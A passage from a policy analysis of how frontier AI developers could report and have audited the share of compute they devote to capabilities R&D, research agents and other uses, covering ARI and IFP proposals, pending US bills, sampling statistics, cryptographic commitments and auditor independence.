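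The same problem affects broader plans to use securities law. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which public companies use for important news, and describe their AI strategy and risks in their annual reports. The proposal focuses on what is material to investors, and a company could reasonably argue that its agents' share of compute is not. The paper also proposes reversing 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting. Without that reversal, a developer could escape these duties by staying private. A rule that specifically required developers to report compute shares would avoid both problems.

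### ARI and IFP's proposals

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes federal safety standards, government inspections, and confidential reports on the automation of AI research. In October, ARI proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI and give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

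Also in August, IFP published recommendations in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to prepare ways to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP wants companies to publish much more about their compute but opposes requiring them to do so.

| | ARI, August blueprint | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million in yearly training spending | Leading AI companies and industry bodies |
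| Compute figures | Share of compute devoted to autonomous work, in each of four categories | Breakdown by type of work, and compute for AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones |
| Recipient | Federal regulator | Mainly the public |
| Frequency | Quarterly, and within four business days of discovering a material change | No fixed schedule |
| Confidentiality | Confidential filings, with public summaries for one category and aggregated reports | Exceptions for sensitive breakthroughs, some of which only the government might see |
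| Legal force | Compulsory, with penalties for knowingly false statements | Voluntary |

ARI modelled its schedule on the quarterly and urgent reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the earlier example, research agents quadrupled their share of compute on 1 March, and a quarterly report first showed an increase on 30 April. An urgent report would reach the regulator within about a week of the change if the developer noticed it immediately. A share that rose by 25% every quarter might never change enough at once to trigger an urgent report, but the quarterly reports would show the increase.

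The compute figure in ARI's plan measures how automated each category of research is, but not how the company divides its compute among the categories. Suppose autonomous work uses 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% of the compute in the four categories. If each category gets the same amount of compute, autonomous work uses 30% of all R&D compute. If the least automated category gets 70% of the compute and the others get 10% each, it uses only 18%. The regulator would need to know each category's share of compute to tell these cases apart.

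The agents' share of compute can fall even while the compute they use grows, so the regulator would also need an index of that compute. Both figures would depend on what counts as autonomous, since an engineer may approve a run that agents designed and launched. ARI proposes setting the broad categories in law and leaving such measurement rules to the regulator.

Developers would also have to report what share of the agents' autonomous outputs a human examined, and whether supervisors had enough time and information to judge the work and could intervene before anyone used it. This would help the regulator interpret the compute figures. If the agents' compute doubled but people examined the same number of outputs, oversight would probably have weakened. ARI treats companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the agents replaced, only as a supplement because they are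 harder to audit.

A company would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, but not for correcting its own mistakes in good faith. ARI also promises that no developer would be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. These protections should reduce companies' incentive to understate their automation but wouldn't remove it, because the findings could lead to stricter reporting duties and safety standards.

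IFP asks for a more detailed breakdown of compute use into pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other post-training, R&D other than training, and serving customers. The breakdown has no separate line for internal inference. Compute used by research agents would probably be counted under R&D other than training, along with experiments and synthetic data, so readers could not compare internal with external inference. The comparison between AI-designed and human-designed experiments would be better evidence of automation, if companies could agree on how to classify experiments planned jointly by a researcher and an agent.

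It also proposes that companies break down their progress by cause, including better algorithms, better data and more training, and describe how their research staff and AI use are changing. These disclosures would help readers judge whether a rise in agents' compute was speeding up progress. They would also help competitors estimate a company's research productivity, especially alongside the compute breakdown.

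IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand most industry-level technical metrics, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial concerns. The first argument is convincing for general findings about how AI improves with compute, but less so for how a company actually splits its compute between training methods, which competitors that are behind could learn from. Since disclosure would be voluntary, a company that had automated its research unusually fast could publish nothing.

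The two proposals would work well together. A regulator could receive exact shares every quarter, including the agents' compute use, while the public received a coarser breakdown that combined pre-training and reinforcement learning. ARI would publish annual aggregates, but its rules cover only a few companies, so the regulator would first need to check that rivals could not work out each other's figures by subtraction.

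### Cost, leaks and misuse

Reporting would probably cost developers little. ARI's thresholds exclude small companies, and the companies they cover already have to track their chips to plan training runs. These companies would also have to label their workloads consistently and record which jobs agents had started, but this extra work would cost little compared with the $100 million or more they spend on training each year.

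The government may find it harder to use the reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. IFP recommends at least $84 million and earlier proposed 184 staff. METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. If each quarterly filing from five developers needed that much work, the government would need about 12 full-time analysts. It could afford them, but would have to compete with AI companies for qualified people.

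A central store of confidential filings would attract spies and could leak. ARI proposes protecting the filings with security measures suited to their sensitivity and exempting trade secrets from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. The exemption wouldn't stop hackers, and the Act doesn't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee could demand the filings and publish parts of them.

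A leak of ARI's figures would do limited damage. Rivals would learn how far each company had automated its research, but not the size or dates of its next training run. The figures could become much more sensitive if regulators created narrow subcategories, such as one for pre-training alone. The store should therefore contain only the shares and their supporting explanations, and the detailed logs should stay at the company, where inspectors can examine them.

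Officials could also misuse the information. Associated Press reports that the White House recently asked the federal AI centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear political interference in the centre's findings. ARI itself complains that the administration regularly blocks model releases on unspecified criteria. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An official who knew how much each company depended on its research agents could threaten the company with the most to lose from a restriction.

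ARI limits government power in several ways. An emergency order to halt development would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would do little to stop officials from using confidential filings to pressure developers informally. A law could forbid officials to use the filings for anything other than their original purpose, require a record of who reads them, and let an inspector general investigate.

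One of IFP's criteria for policy is to avoid creating regulators that others could easily misuse, including by concentrating power in a few companies. Public reporting is less open to this kind of abuse because everyone sees the same figures. But voluntary publication lets companies control the evidence, and a government that learns about a rapid change late may respond with cruder restrictions.

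### Competing bills

Judging by their published descriptions, none of the main federal bills requires the kind of company-wide breakdown that either group wants. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act comes closest. It would require information on the computing power used to train and run a model, according to Alston & Bird. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that the FTC would write the detailed requirements. A figure for running a model might not show whether customers or the company's own agents were using it.

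According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models. Congress could add compute shares to these reports without creating a new system. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when an internal model shows, without being prompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research. The report would give notice that the model had reached this threshold of ability, so a company would not have to say how much compute it gave the model afterwards.

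Some proposals would also restrict state regulation. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft from June that would require independent safety audits but block state laws on model development for three years. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a developer's plan to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Anthropic's draft bill from October would override certain state laws. If Congress passed one of these proposals without a compute requirement, states might be unable to add their own. ARI would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

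The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI, but the president can veto its bills. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* notes that an override needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Given the majorities Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might attract that much support, but does not mention compute reports.

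The administration's task force is due to make recommendations by about 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering compulsory reporting, mainly of incidents. Dean and Larsen's suggestion is the easiest route for now, because a company can add a compute report to its California framework without waiting for federal action.

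## Checking a summary without publishing the records behind it

If a company added a compute report to its California framework, readers would still have to take its figures on trust. An independent auditor could check the figures against records that the company never publishes. According to Lifland, the auditor has to establish that the compute it can see went to the uses the company claims, and that the company has no compute the auditor can't see.

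Suppose a developer reports that capabilities R&D took 40% of its 500,000 H100-equivalents. If a quarter of the remaining work is also capabilities R&D, the true share is 55%. If every label is right but the developer left out another 100,000 rented chips, all doing capabilities R&D, the true share is 50%. Reading the logs more carefully would uncover the wrong labels but not the missing chips.

### Lifland's case for verified disclosure

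Lifland is mainly interested in pacing, which means delaying when developers reach a given level of capability. He argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate compute, since they could otherwise move forbidden work to unmonitored compute.

Even rules that don't mention compute can require an auditor to account for all of a company's chips. Suppose a law made companies wait several months before using a new model for their own research. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model, which means telling internal jobs from customers' jobs and accounting for all the chips. If a law required safeguards, such as monitoring of AI agents, the auditor would have to confirm that the monitoring was active on all the company's compute. If the penalty for breaking that law was a pause in training,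 the auditor would also have to confirm that no data centre was still training.

Lifland argues that delaying training runs is much less effective than slowing research as a whole. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while they wait for permission to train, the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in capability. To slow research, a regulator would have to limit experiments and research agents. Those consist of many jobs of all sizes, so the regulator couldn't enforce the limit just by watching for one enormous run.

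Lifland considers publication useful but less necessary than verification, since a regulator can enforce a limit with a confidential audit. Publication matters more for getting companies to slow down in the first place. Dean and Larsen hope that if competitors and the public can trust a company that says it is pacing, other companies will follow. No American law currently limits how companies allocate compute, so for now the pressure would have to come from people who read the reports. That makes publication more important than Lifland considers it.

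Lifland rates his confidence as "Medium" and says he wouldn't be surprised if he had missed important considerations. The most serious objection is that an audit can only confirm that a company applied a definition correctly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to capture exactly which work improves capabilities. They would settle for one that reasonable experts mostly apply in the same way and that errs towards counting work as capabilities. An auditor could use such a definition, but a company might report an accurate share while AI progress slowed much less than that share implied.

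Regular audited reports may also be more than a regulator needs. In August, AI Futures Project suggested that if the government imposed harsh penalties, whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute allocation. This would be cheaper than auditing every job. It would probably work well for a large violation that many employees knew about, but badly for borderline classifications or a contract that only a few executives had seen. Lifland's argument is therefore better support for the claim that somebody must be able to check the allocation, which it supports strongly, than for any particular form of report.

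Compute shares are the wrong evidence for some rules. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* drafts a system for an agreement between rival states. One possible rule in the draft is that a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, must stay readable enough to monitor. Two companies could have identical compute shares even if only one of them followed this rule. Lifland accepts that some proposals need other kinds of verification as well.

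### An audit from inventory to opinion

A compute audit could follow roughly the same order as a financial audit, starting with what the company has and ending with a signed opinion. In the example below, a developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents reports on a two-week period.

The auditor first needs an inventory of every chip the company can use, with its type, location and starting date. To test whether the listed chips exist, the auditor can pick some from the list and look for them in the data centre. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor can pick chips in the data centre and look for them on the list. Neither test will find chips in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

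Ownership records do not reliably show which data centres exist. National Law Review's *AI Data Center Construction* (2026) describes how companies finance AI data centres through joint ventures, special-purpose companies, and sale-and-leaseback deals, and finds that they disclose these arrangements inconsistently. The inventory should therefore cover every chip on which the developer can run jobs, whoever owns it.

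Supplier contracts and invoices are a second source, but outsiders can't see most of them. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) describe Anthropic's S-1 as the first largely audited look at its finances, but complain that it doesn't show how much the company pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. By 3 November, Anthropic also hadn't filed its contracts to buy computing power from these suppliers. An auditor inside the company could read the contracts and compare them with the inventory.

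The auditor can use total spending as a rough check on the company's inventory. At an assumed average price of $1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, the $8.95 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would pay for about 6 billion GPU-hours, or an average of 1.37 million H100-equivalents over the half-year. If the inventory showed only a million, the auditor would ask why, though higher prices or a large bill for other infrastructure might explain the gap.

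The auditor could also ask the cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can tell how much compute a customer's job uses and whether it is large-scale training or inference, mostly from non-confidential information they already have. Their records are valuable because the developer doesn't write them. But the providers aren't entirely neutral. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that some of the firms that sell Anthropic computing power also finance it and sell its models.

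Electricity use is harder to hide than paperwork, but it is a less precise check. OpenAI's reported 1.9 gigawatts and Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the developer in the example should use roughly 550 megawatts. An auditor with electricity records for the whole region could easily detect a missing data centre, but not a missing 1% of the chips, because power use also depends on the weather, the type of chip and how heavily the chips are used. Power readings are more useful for checking whether chips are idle, since idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones.

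Next, the auditor recalculates the totals from the workload log. The auditor's own program can do this on the company's premises, so the log never has to leave the building. The program converts each chip to H100-equivalents, looks for duplicate entries and adds up the categories. The auditor then compares the total with the inventory.

| | Million GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in the inventory (500,000 chips for 336 hours) | 168.0 | 100% |
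| Workloads in the log | 154.0 | 91.7% |
| Idle chips, consistent with power readings | 11.8 | 7.0% |
| Unexplained | 2.2 | 1.3% |

The unexplained 2.2 million GPU-hours might come from a logging fault or from new racks that started later than planned. At 40% utilisation, that is enough compute for about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But 26 such gaps in a year would add up to 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's highest estimate for training GPT-4o. The auditor should therefore keep a running total of unexplained compute instead of starting from zero every fortnight.

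The totals could match even if many jobs were mislabelled, so the auditor also examines a random sample of jobs. For each one, the auditor might read the code, look at the data and ask the person responsible what the job was for. The auditor then publishes an opinion on the reported shares, with an estimate of how wrong they could be.

### How sample size affects the estimate

Suppose the developer reports that 64% of its compute went to capabilities R&D. The auditor ignores the company's labels and picks 400 GPU-hours at random, so a job that used twice as much compute is twice as likely to come up. The auditor finds that 256 of the 400, or 64%, were capabilities R&D. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

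Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of draws. With p = 0.64 and n = 400, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 59.3% to 68.7%. If the auditor repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

| Draws | Margin for a 64% share | Margin for a 4% share |
|---|---|---|
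| 100 | ±9.4 points | ±3.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.7 points | ±1.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 points | ±1.0 points |
| 8,900 | ±1.0 points | ±0.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many draws, which is a lot of work if a person has to investigate each job. Small categories have smaller margins in percentage points but larger ones relative to their size. With 400 draws, a safety share reported as 4% could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

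The auditor can do much better by using the company's labels and estimating how often they are wrong. Suppose 12 of the 400 labels are wrong: 10 draws of capabilities R&D had another label, and 2 draws of other work had the capabilities label. The company has then understated capabilities R&D by 8 draws in 400, or 2 points, and the best estimate is 66%. The margin now depends on the errors alone:

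1.96 × √((0.03 − 0.02²) ÷ 400) ≈ 1.7 points

The same number of draws now gives a much narrower interval, 64.3% to 67.7%. The reported 64% is just below it, so the auditor would have good reason to ask for a correction. If the unexplained 1.3% of capacity was also capabilities R&D, the true share could be as high as 68.1%.

An auditor can also examine every large job and sample only the small ones. If the large jobs account for 70% of the compute, sampling error affects only the other 30%. The margin would then fall from 4.7 points in the first method to about 1.4, assuming the small jobs had a similar mix of uses.

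These margins cover only sampling error. If two competent auditors would disagree about 5% of the jobs, a larger sample won't settle the disagreement. Many draws may also come from one project, so that a single wrong judgement about the project affects all of them. Nor can a sample include chips that are missing from the account it is drawn from.

### What Dean and Larsen would publish

Dean and Larsen propose a fortnightly report in which a company would publish its allocation, its chip-conversion ratios and the random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects mentioned earlier. The company would also explain how it made the estimate and how the auditor checked it, analyse possible mistakes, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate.

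In the example, readers would learn about the 2.2 million unexplained GPU-hours and the 12 wrong labels. Publishing these figures seems safe, because readers could infer little from either about when a training run started or how large it is. Readers could also see whether the same gap appeared every fortnight.

The 30 projects would let outside researchers judge some of the labels. If all 30 looked genuine, the researchers could be 95% confident that no more than about 9.5% of non-capabilities R&D compute had the wrong label. Since this category takes 4% of capacity in Dean and Larsen's illustration, the mislabelled compute would be less than 0.4% of the fleet. The result depends on honest descriptions, and it doesn't cover capabilities work that the company has labelled as serving customers or as idle.

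The samples could reveal some of a company's strategy. They leave out capabilities R&D, so they wouldn't describe the next pre-training run or the experiments behind it. But a description of an unusual safety test might indicate that a new model with a particular ability was nearly ready. The samples could also reveal product work, which can count as non-capabilities R&D and would interest competitors.

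Repeated samples also reveal more than a single one. A project with 1% of non-capabilities compute will probably be missing from any one report, but it has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in six months of fortnightly reports. Readers could also estimate a project's share from how often it came up. A project with 10% of the compute would account for about 39 of the 390 draws over those six months, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. By then, competitors would have a fairly complete list of the company's larger safety and product projects, with their approximate sizes.

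For most safety research this is tolerable, since companies often publish the results anyway. For the rest, the auditor could read the full descriptions while the public gets a sentence or two, perhaps a few months later. A company could also keep a sensitive project off the list by counting it as capabilities R&D. That would overstate the share of compute the company spends on capabilities, which Westover and Sheffield consider the more acceptable error.

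### The 6% error estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to skew its figures when they have no consequences, but once a limit on capabilities R&D starts to cost it money, it will be more tempted to decide borderline cases in its own favour. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under this pressure.

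Dean and Larsen based the 6% figure on their reasoning about how well those measures would work, not on a trial. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail". The figure is best read as a target for auditors to test.

The effect of the 6% error also depends on whether it is 6% of the reported figure or 6% of all compute. They estimate that limiting capabilities R&D to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely fast progress driven by AI research on AI) by about a year. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reported 15% would be using at most 15.9%. If it is 6% of all compute, the company could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the limit allows. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 6% of all compute is about 104,000 H100-equivalents,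 which could perform 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

Even with the larger error, a check could confirm the change in Dean and Larsen's illustration, where the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. The error would be too large for anyone to enforce a strict limit or usefully estimate a 4% safety share.

A pilot could measure how well an auditor catches wrong labels in a company's log. An independent team would add a known set of wrong labels to a copy of the log, and the auditor would try to find them without knowing how many there were. The pilot wouldn't show whether the inventory was complete.

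### Cryptographic commitments and proofs

Cryptography could let outsiders check some of this work without seeing the log. The simplest tool is a commitment, which fixes data at a certain date without revealing it. The company combines each log entry with a secret random number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Changing one digit of the entry would produce a different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the entry. The random number stops people from confirming a guess at an entry by hashing it and comparing the strings.

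The company then hashes the strings together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one string remains, which it publishes. If the auditor later asks for a particular entry, the company reveals it along with the other strings needed to recalculate the published one. For a log with a million entries, that takes about 20 strings of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte. If the auditor chooses the sample after the company has published its string, the company can't find out which entries will be checked and correct only those before publishing.

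Some commitments can also be added together. In a common version, the Pedersen commitment, g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group, x is the secret figure and r is a random number:

C(x, r) = g^x × h^r

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their figures:

C(x, r) × C(y, s) = g^(x + y) × h^(r + s) = C(x + y, r + s)

Suppose a company publishes separate cryptographic commitments to one job of 96,000 GPU-hours and another of 12,400. Anyone can multiply the two commitments, and the company can then show that the product is a commitment to the sum, 108,400, without revealing the size of either job. Readers could check the published total for a whole category against its hidden entries in the same way. The company would also have to prove that none of the entries was negative, since a negative entry would reduce the total.

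A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a more complicated statement while revealing nothing else. A company could use one to prove that its published shares follow from the committed log under the published conversion ratios. Calculating the shares mostly involves multiplication and addition, so the proof should be practical even for a large log. Proving all the arithmetic in a large training run would take far more computation than the run itself.

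None of these methods shows that the log was true when the company wrote it. If an employee gave a training job the wrong label, the company could commit to that label and prove that it calculated the total correctly. Someone still has to check the log against what the chips did.

One way to check a summary is to repeat part of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune or run a model. It divides the work into blocks, commits to each one as the job runs, and lets the customer check a random selection afterwards, which the cloud company doesn't know in advance. If 1% of the blocks were wrong, checking 100 would find at least one of them 63% of the time, and checking 300 would do so 95% of the time. In tests, AFTUNE slowed training only slightly, and the overhead of checking was modest. But fine-tuning jobs are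 usually far smaller than the largest pre-training runs, and AFTUNE can't find jobs that were never declared.

Secure hardware can also connect a summary to the records behind it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code without letting the computer's operator see or change it, and produces a signed statement of which code it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs AI models in such environments, with a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model and its instructions. The paper describes running models this way as "becoming operationally feasible". An auditor could use such a system to confirm, without reading any conversations, that a job had run a particular customer model. This would help with customers whose transcripts the developer doesn't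 keep.

Proving that something did not happen is much harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method in which a developer provides verified records of every job in its data centres. If the jobs account for the full capacity and none belonged to a training run above a certain size, no such run took place. As in the audit above, the jobs are compared with the inventory, but readers wouldn't have to see the jobs. The method works only if nearly all the chips can produce reliable records.

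Checking a summary against the activity of the chips is difficult because training and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic and are hard to tell apart at the level of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains this problem and suggests combining several methods to rule out violations for a large part of the chips' time, such as re-running some of the declared jobs and limiting the network connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't join a large run.

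By late 2026 these tools were at very different stages. A company could start publishing commitments to its log almost immediately, because the method is old and cheap. Secure hardware for inference was on sale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a field still developing components and pilots for claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference and not training". The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gave a more optimistic assessment, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people could verify then or in the near future. That assessment is reasonable for an audit with access to the company, but too optimistic for a purely technical check of a whole fleet.

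Some of the older cryptography may also need replacing, such as Pedersen commitments, because a company with a powerful enough quantum computer could open an old one as a different figure. Commitments based on hash functions are much less vulnerable, so they are better for records that must remain reliable for years. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that American government agencies and several large technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

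### Auditor independence and access

Cryptography reduces how much an auditor has to see, but someone still has to visit the data centres, read the contracts and decide what counts as capabilities R&D. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors check developers' safety and security claims with deep access to confidential information, including compute allocation. A company could show the most sensitive records to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

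They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

This is a problem for Lifland's second requirement. To be sure that a company has no hidden compute, an auditor has to rule out a fairly serious deception, which is what the fourth level is for. An auditor today could honestly report finding no sign of missing chips after checking the contracts, invoices and power use, but couldn't give the near-certainty that a strict limit on AI development might need.

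Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and to wait before moving between auditing and jobs at AI companies. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. For compute reports, independence from cloud providers also matters, because the auditor has to judge whether the providers' invoices are complete.

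Current practice falls well short of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. An auditor who received a finished spreadsheet a few days before publication could check very little beyond the addition.

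Some companies are giving evaluators more access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants AI legislation to require such evaluators as well as audits. AI Futures Project similarly wants auditors with the access of privileged employees to check whether the compute a company reports as serving customers was really used for that.

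Someone working inside the company can ask a researcher what a job was for, which helps a lot with doubtful labels. It helps less with missing compute, because an ordinary employee may not know about every lease. The auditor would also need the finance department's records and permission to contact suppliers. The contract should include these rights from the start, because Anthropic was able to drop the check of its compute allocation partway through METR's review.

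*Auditor in a box* proposes a way to examine sensitive records more often. The company and the auditor would agree on an AI model and put it in a secured system, where it could repeatedly check the company's internal practices. For a compute report, the model could read millions of log entries and return only the shares of compute use and a list of doubtful jobs. The two sides would still have to agree on what the system should do and how to handle its mistakes. A human would also need to review a sample of its decisions, because an error in the model could otherwise affect every report in the same way.

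Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and want the findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A compute auditor could run automated checks of the logs every fortnight and repeat the full inventory once or twice a year. If the company started using a new data centre between inventories, the old audit opinion would no longer cover the whole fleet, and the auditor would have to inspect the new site before signing the next report.

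## What compute shares can show about acceleration

Even if an auditor confirmed every figure in a compute report, an overseer would still have to interpret them. Anyone who treats compute shares as a warning of acceleration makes three assumptions: that inputs such as compute drive gains in capability, that allocation measures the most important inputs, and that changes in allocation appear early enough to act on.

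### Inputs and capability

For several years, larger training runs reliably produced better models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because larger runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and because scaling laws roughly predicted what a run of a given size would achieve. The relationship still holds if the method stays the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula relates the training budget to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training data to model size is fixed.

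But developers keep changing their methods, and some methods achieve far more per FLOP than others. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, although Epoch AI estimates that this stage used only a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many much less. These included models that were the most capable in the world when they came out, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. At 40% utilisation, the fleet that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. A leading model's training run could therefore take less than 3% of a quarter's compute, and pre-training's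 share might hardly change when the run began.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that better algorithms have driven so much recent progress that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, 机器之心 reports. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI R&D, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. If he is right, a company-wide account of compute is better evidence than the size of any single run, but neither reliably indicates how capable the next model will be.

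### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the amount of computation with how well a developer uses it:

Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured against a base period. If a developer's new methods reach the same performance with a third of the compute, its efficiency has tripled.

A public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, shows how much training efficiency can improve without more hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold gain made in 82 steps. Methods that work on a small model do not always work on a large one, so leading developers may have improved more slowly or more quickly than this.

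Suppose a developer's physical compute and its efficiency both triple in a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. In the second year, physical compute triples again, but the table gives two possibilities for efficiency.

| | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Pre-training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| After one year | 3 | 3 | 9 | 20% |
| After two years, if efficiency triples again | 9 | 9 | 81 | 20% |
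| After two years, if efficiency grows ninefold | 9 | 27 | 243 | 20% |

In the last row, effective compute grew 27-fold in the second year, and its doubling time fell from 3.8 months to 2.5. If benchmark scores rise by a fixed number of points each time effective compute triples, progress was 50% faster in the second year than in the first. Pre-training's share stayed at 20%, and every other share could also have stayed the same. An index of total compute would be 900 in both cases.

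Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where METR found that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the recent acceleration. In this simple model, if physical compute continued to triple each year, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in a year to double the first year's pace.

Developers with identical shares can also progress at very different rates. The three hypothetical developers below each use 20% of their compute for pre-training, 35% for experiments, 10% for research agents and 35% for customers.

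| Growth over one year | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Efficiency | 3 times | 9 times | 2 times |
| Effective compute | 9 times | 27 times | 3 times |
| Pace compared with A | 100% | 150% | 50% |
| Index of total compute | 300 | 300 | 150 |

B progresses three times as fast as C, but the shares don't show this. An index of total compute would distinguish C from the others, but not A from B. The difference between A and B might come from better researchers or a lucky discovery, neither of which appears in a compute report. It might also come from better research agents, because a more capable model can do more research on the same 10% of the chips.

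Developers can also benefit from compute that another company used. Microsoft trained phi-4, a small model, partly on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Better tools, such as software that lets a model edit and run code, can also make a model more useful without further training. Compute shares therefore measure one important input fairly well but leave out several others.

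### How much warning an overseer gets

A change in allocation can come well before a better model. Suppose a developer triples the compute for its research agents in February, the agents discover a better training method in May, and the developer uses it in a run that ends in August. A quarterly report published on 30 April would give an overseer more than three months' warning.

Compute shares give much less warning if a company trains quickly. On a fifth of Anthropic's estimated fleet, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 days at 40% utilisation. A company could discover a method, train a model with it and start using the model between two quarterly reports, although post-training and safety tests would add some time.

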